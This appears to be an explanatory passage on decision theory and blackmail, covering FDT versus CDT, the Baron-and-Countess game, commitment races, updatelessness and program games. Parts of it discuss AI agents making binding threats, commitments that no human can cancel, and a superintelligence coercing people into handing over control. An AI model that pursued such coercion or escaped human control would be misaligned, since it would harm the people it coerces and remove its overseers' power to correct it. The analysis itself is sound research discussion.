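Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked that way, supposing that it output "pay" would imply both that the letter arrives and that it does not. The agent's probabilities may also become incoherent, since it would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something that follows from them. It is unclear, too, what else should change under this supposition. If a different output in one problem brings different outputs in others,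 an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. Schwarz asks why the agent should not simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who refuses, which could at least be true.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a CDT agent also has to imagine something impossible when it compares its options, because in a deterministic world it can take only one action. If it faces a perfect predictor, they say, it imagines that the predictor fails at exactly that moment. Schwarz disagrees, saying that the established versions of CDT do not require impossible suppositions. When we imagine someone choosing differently, he says, we can simply imagine that their decision procedure had a different output.

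FDT does not yet include a way to find out whether Bob's model of Alice counts as the same function as her own reasoning. This gap matters little in mechanical blackmail, because that case is defined so that the prediction matches the choice. The basilisk case has no such guarantee, so Alice can't use FDT to tell whether her refusal would make any difference to Bob.

### An agent who values defiance

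Schwarz thinks it is easier to resist blackmail by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. A very proud person might prefer being ruined along with the blackmailer to giving in. For that person, refusing has the best causal consequences, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave them alone. To build an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would similarly keep CDT and make the agent care what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

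For pride to make an agent refuse in mechanical blackmail, defiance would have to be worth more than $999,000 to it, the difference between the harm and the demand. Pride can even protect an agent from retro blackmail without any theory of logical links, because if the agent was proud from the start, the researcher will find that pride in the original code. But an agent with a fixed amount of pride will give in to a large enough threat, even from a perfect predictor, whereas an FDT agent facing a perfect predictor refuses however large the threat. An agent with unlimited pride would also refuse any threat, but that would include threats from blackmailers who threaten everyone alike, whom it would be better to pay.

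Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent needs neither special desires nor a way to bind itself, since it already acts as it would have precommitted to act. Even after receiving the letter, it doesn't want to switch to CDT, because it expects agents who would switch to get more letters. They also think predictors will matter more as AI systems become common, since programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. The 2022 commenter on Schwarz's post objected instead that changing an agent's goals to correct its strategy leaves no standard for comparing decision theories. That matters to someone looking for the right theory, but pride is enough for a person who only wants blackmailers to leave them alone. However, neither pride nor FDT would deter a blackmailer who committed to punishing refusers before considering what they would do.

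## Which side can commit first

If a blackmailer works out before deciding that a target would refuse to comply, he has no reason to threaten her. But he can commit too. If he binds himself to punish every refusal, whatever the target is like, her refusal no longer deters him, and once she knows this she would do better to comply. Each side therefore wants the other to treat its own commitment as fixed.

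### The Baron and the Countess

Stuart Armstrong gave a numerical example of this problem on LessWrong in 2010, following a model Yudkowsky had presented at the decision theory workshop. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair, and each would lose 100 if it became public. The Baron wants the Countess to pay him 10. She can pay or refuse, and he has four policies for responding to her choice.

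| Baron's policy | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reveal | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The last policy earns the Baron the most, so he adopts it and she pays. He never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. She would still pay if he also vowed to burn down his own palace.

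The Baron wins because he works out how she would respond to each of his policies, while she treats his policy as fixed and chooses her best response to it. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". If they swap positions, she keeps her money. A Baron who treats her policy as fixed will stay silent whether she pays or refuses, because revealing the affair always costs him 100. Paying would then lose her 10 and refusing would lose her nothing, so she refuses. If he commits to revealing the affair unless she pays, and she commits to refusing, each without regard to the other, he reveals it and both lose 100.

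Commenters asked what stopped the Countess from precommitting never to respond to blackmail. Someone replied that nothing did, and that the model showed only that a Countess designed in a particular way is open to blackmail. Another commenter complained that Armstrong had assumed away the hard part, which is getting anyone to believe you will do something you would clearly rather not do.

They also argued about timing. One user held that whoever precommits first wins, because once the Baron has bound himself, a later vow by the Countess can't stop him. Another replied that "first" means nothing here, since an agent's source code already determines what it will do. A third, FAWS, combined both points by proposing that the winner is the side that gets the other to learn of its commitment while the other is still willing to make an exception. On this view, an agent that never makes such exceptions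 behaves as if it had committed before everyone else, even if it has never thought about blackmail before.

On this reading, the order of events matters little. Alice lives long before Bob, but if she works out his program, treats it as settled and then chooses what is best for her, Bob has in effect moved first. Alice has in effect moved first if she would refuse to comply whatever she found in his program, and Bob takes that into account when he decides whether to punish people like her.

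### Demanding nine dollars out of ten

A game described by Vladimir Slepnev in 2011 and discussed in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* suggests that a UDT agent might not do better than Armstrong's Countess, even though the Countess is a very simple program. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything.

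One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human doesn't understand UDT in detail but has heard that the agent predicts very well, and so writes 9, confident that it will foresee this and adapt. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, which gets it $1, because any higher number would get it nothing. The agent's best reply to any number x is 10 − x, so the human can get any amount up to $9 by writing it. If both players reasoned like the human, they would both write 9 and get nothing.

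Yet UDT is supposed to refuse retro blackmail, where the researcher predicts the agent from its original code. A version of UDT that searches for proofs shows why the two cases differ. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a policy that provably leads to each. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is losing nothing. The agent can prove that refusing leads to this outcome because the researcher's prediction comes from the agent's own program, so it refuses. In the demand game, the human's 9 doesn't come from running the agent's program. The best outcome the agent can prove it will get is $1, so it accepts that.

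Some LessWrong users saw no puzzle in this. They compared a human who is bound to write 9 to a rock with "9" painted on it, which nobody can bargain with. A reply posted thirteen years later rejected the comparison, because the human picked 9 after thinking about how the agent reasons. UDT sets aside its observations when it chooses a policy, but it still adapts to anything it can calculate, including what the human will write. A threatener can exploit this by settling on punishing all refusers without first asking how they would respond. A UDT agent that works out that he has done this, and is sure he isn't bluffing, may give in. The agent could avoid this by setting aside the results of its calculations too, but nobody has found a way to do that without creating other problems.

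### Commitment races

In 2019, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo named the general problem a "commitment race". An agent that looks only at future consequences will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat. When two such agents meet, each wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins. If both do it, they crash. Like FAWS, he stressed that "first" refers to what each agent has learned about the other and need not match clock time.

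Agents racing to commit first have a reason to do so while they still know very little. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo thought an AI would have a strong incentive to do it early, perhaps before thinking the subject through.

Two agents can end up fighting even if they only want to resist bullies. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish unfair demands but use different standard rules for a fair division. Suppose they have $10 to divide, and B has no use for more than $4. The Nash rule maximises the product of their gains and gives A $6 and B $4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which comes to about $7.14 for A and $2.86 for B. If each has committed to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to $11.14, and they fight even though neither thinks it is bullying the other.

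One reader objected that a driver in a game of chicken can counter an opponent who removes their own steering wheel by wearing a blindfold, since a commitment is useless if the other side never learns of it. Declining to model a future AI, as Yudkowsky advised in 2010, is equivalent to wearing the blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on whatever you already believe, and that the other driver can still see you.

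*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that people may want AI agents to be able to make binding commitments so that the agents can trust each other, but that the same ability would make their threats credible. A commitment may also be believable only if no human can cancel it, which gives people who want to win these contests a reason to hand more control to AI.

### Accepting five times out of six

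Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Suppose he and another player have $10 to divide, and he thinks $5 each is fair. The other player demands $6 and will leave both with nothing unless he agrees. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Since 5/6 of $6 is $5, the demand would earn slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player would have done better to ask for the fair share.

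If he agrees 82% of the time, the other player averages $4.92, which is 8 cents less than the fair split would pay. He averages $3.28, which is 72 cents less than if he always gave in. He has to refuse larger demands more often. The table gives the limiting values, and he would accept slightly less often than it shows.

| Demand | Chance of accepting | Demander's average | Responder's average | Responder's payoff if he always accepts |
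|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

The Countess could use the same method. If she pays 90% of the time, the Baron's threat earns him 9 − 10 = −1 on average, so he would do better to leave her alone. If he threatens her anyway, she loses 19 on average, compared with 10 if she always paid and 100 if she never did. She can pay this often and still deter him only because revealing the affair would hurt him so much. Bob, by contrast, lost so little by punishing Alice that his threat broke even once it raised her chance of helping from 10% to 10.9%. To deter Bob, Alice has to refuse almost as often as if he had never threatened her.

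The reply assumes that the responder knows what is fair. If the other player believes $6 is their fair share, the deal still falls through about one time in six, even though neither player is trying to exploit the other. This is much better than certain conflict, but the losses grow the more the players disagree about what is fair.

It also assumes that the demand came from someone who responds to incentives. A boulder rolls down a hill however often drivers swerve, so a driver should always swerve. But an agent might exploit this by turning itself into something like a boulder, or by sending one. The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that this would gain the agent nothing, because other superintelligences would deal with whoever made the boulder. A commenter adds that if most "rocks" were unfair agents in disguise, others would come to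 suspect all rocks and punish their possible makers. That seems plausible where agents know a lot about each other's origins, but it offers less protection to a target who can't tell a disguised threat from a natural hazard.

Wei Dai wrote that he had been thinking about commitment races since 2009 without much progress, and that he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, but couldn't derive one from first principles.

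Kokotajlo largely accepted the reply as an account of what rational agents would do. He was less sure that the AIs people build would be rational in that sense, but he expected them to cope at least as well as humans, who often pay ransoms and yet live in societies where kidnapping is rare. Another commenter was more pessimistic. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, but a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI with the superintelligence's goals and hand over control, which is very close to what the basilisk demands.

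### Deciding what to ignore

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024) argues that superintelligences can't avoid these conflicts just by being updateless, as many people on LessWrong had expected them to. An agent can let its actions depend on what it learns about others, which helps it avoid crashes but lets them steer it, as the human steers the UDT agent by writing 9. It can also ignore what it learns, which protects it from pressure but may lead it into a fight it could have seen coming. An updateless agent has to choose between these options using its prior beliefs. If several agents start out confident that the others will back down, they may all commit to aggression and all lose.

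Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide which information should affect which actions, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. He had seen no convincing argument that superintelligences would converge on compatible beliefs or ideas of fairness.

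A commenter suggested a compromise in which agents ignore what they observe but always adapt to what they calculate. This would give them no reason to avoid thinking, so races should end sooner. The commenter accepted that such agents would lose some value, as they would in the demand game. Soto replied that others might still exploit these agents, so the compromise is safe only if nearly everyone adopts it.

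Soto also questioned the assumption that enough intelligence will solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating copies of itself, because they improve too. Bargaining may be more like playing a copy, since smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at taking a little more than their share. In his judgement, it was less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would converge on one neat form of updatelessness and coordinate easily. That estimate is subjective, but his argument does put the burden of proof on those who expect agreement.

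### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent using FDT can tell threats from trades by calculation only when the other side has consulted the agent's policy. If the other side may have committed without doing so, an agent that wants to ignore threats but not offers needs another way to tell them apart.

Armstrong tried to pin down the difference in a second story about the same couple. He began with a natural definition, in which the Baron blackmails the Countess if he does something bad for himself that makes sense only as a way to get something out of her, and she would prefer that he couldn't do it. Publishing their letters unless she gives him a vase fits this definition. Then the Baron learns that she owns one of a pair of winged sandals, and sets out to buy the other and sell it to her at a high price. This fits too, because he has no use for a sandal and she would rather have bought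 it herself. After spending 19.98 silver pieces on the sandal, he vows to accept no less than 20. He would gain by selling at 19.99, so the vow makes sense only as a way to put pressure on her. Much ordinary haggling works the same way, so the definition would count it as blackmail too.

In a long LessWrong discussion, one user proposed that blackmail starts with someone harming you relative to a default. You must then choose between an option that is worse for them and one that is better for them, and in the short term you would prefer the latter. If they have done you no harm, they are offering a trade. This definition depends on what counts as the default. The usual suggestion is a no-threat baseline, meaning what the other person would have done if they had no way of influencing you. In the letters example, the baseline is silence. In the sandal example, it depends on the starting point.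 If the Baron had never hoped to sell to the Countess, she could have bought the sandal from the shop, so he has harmed her. But once he owns it, selling it to her for 20 leaves her better off than if he kept it.

A sceptic in the same discussion asked how anyone could work out what such a baseline contains. The sceptic argued that the blackmailer's contact resulted from a more or less deterministic process, so supposing it hadn't happened means supposing something false. Others replied that people reason this way all the time, by imagining the smallest change that would have prevented the contact. That is good enough for everyday purposes, but it gives a programmer little guidance on how to specify the baseline, and it raises Schwarz's complaint about supposing that FDT had a different output again.

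Under another test, a warning is a threat only if the person making it would rather not carry it out. A bank that warns it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying isn't making a threat in this sense, because repossession protects its own interests. A borrower who ignored the warning on principle would lose the house. One commenter found a problem case in the television series *24*. A president's ex-wife holds evidence that would ruin both of them, so she can't credibly threaten to release it. She sells it to his election rival, who would be glad to publish it and offers to keep quiet if the president withdraws. The rival, like the bank, would willingly follow through, yet the whole arrangement looks like blackmail.

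Roko's AI makes a threat by either test, assuming it would otherwise have treated everyone well and would rather not torture anyone. A milder AI that only gave extra rewards to people who had helped it would be harder to classify. Someone who expected it to ignore the past would call the rewards an offer, while someone who expected it to treat everyone equally well would call them a threat.

### Programs that read each other's code

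Much of the mathematics on these questions comes from games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts part of this field into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. In such games, a pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

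Under this definition, the Baron's ability to read the Countess's code can make blackmail an equilibrium. If the two act at the same moment, he does better by staying silent whatever she does, and she does better by refusing whatever he does, so the only equilibrium has no blackmail. But suppose his program reads hers and reveals the affair unless hers pays, and hers always pays. This is also an equilibrium, because refusing would cost her 100 instead of 10, and he already has the most he can get. It is still an equilibrium for him always to stay silent and her always to refuse, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other.

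*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports a related 2023 finding by Kovarik and colleagues. When agents can simulate each other at a cost, they may start to cooperate if distrust was the only obstacle, but simulation can also enable new threats that leave them worse off.

The best-known theorems concern cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because they can prove that if a proof of their mutual cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments in which programs had only partial information about each other, and found that more information led to more cooperation.

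Each FairBot wants its own behaviour to be provable to the other. But the Countess doesn't want the Baron to be able to prove that she will pay, and he doesn't want her to be able to prove that he will back down. A proof that agents can cooperate therefore doesn't show that they will reach Yudkowsky's equilibrium, in which they accept trades and ignore blackmail. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes the problem as symmetrical at first sight, because each side wants to ignore the other's policy and have the other respond to its own. An alliance among the targets, for example, might break the symmetry in their favour, but something else could break it in the blackmailers' favour.

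DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that can renegotiate when their original plans would lead to an outcome bad for both. They prove that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player always prefers to use renegotiation, and that this guarantees each a minimum payoff. Such renegotiation might save the Baron and the Countess from losing 100 each after both had committed, but they would still have to settle whether he gets his 10.
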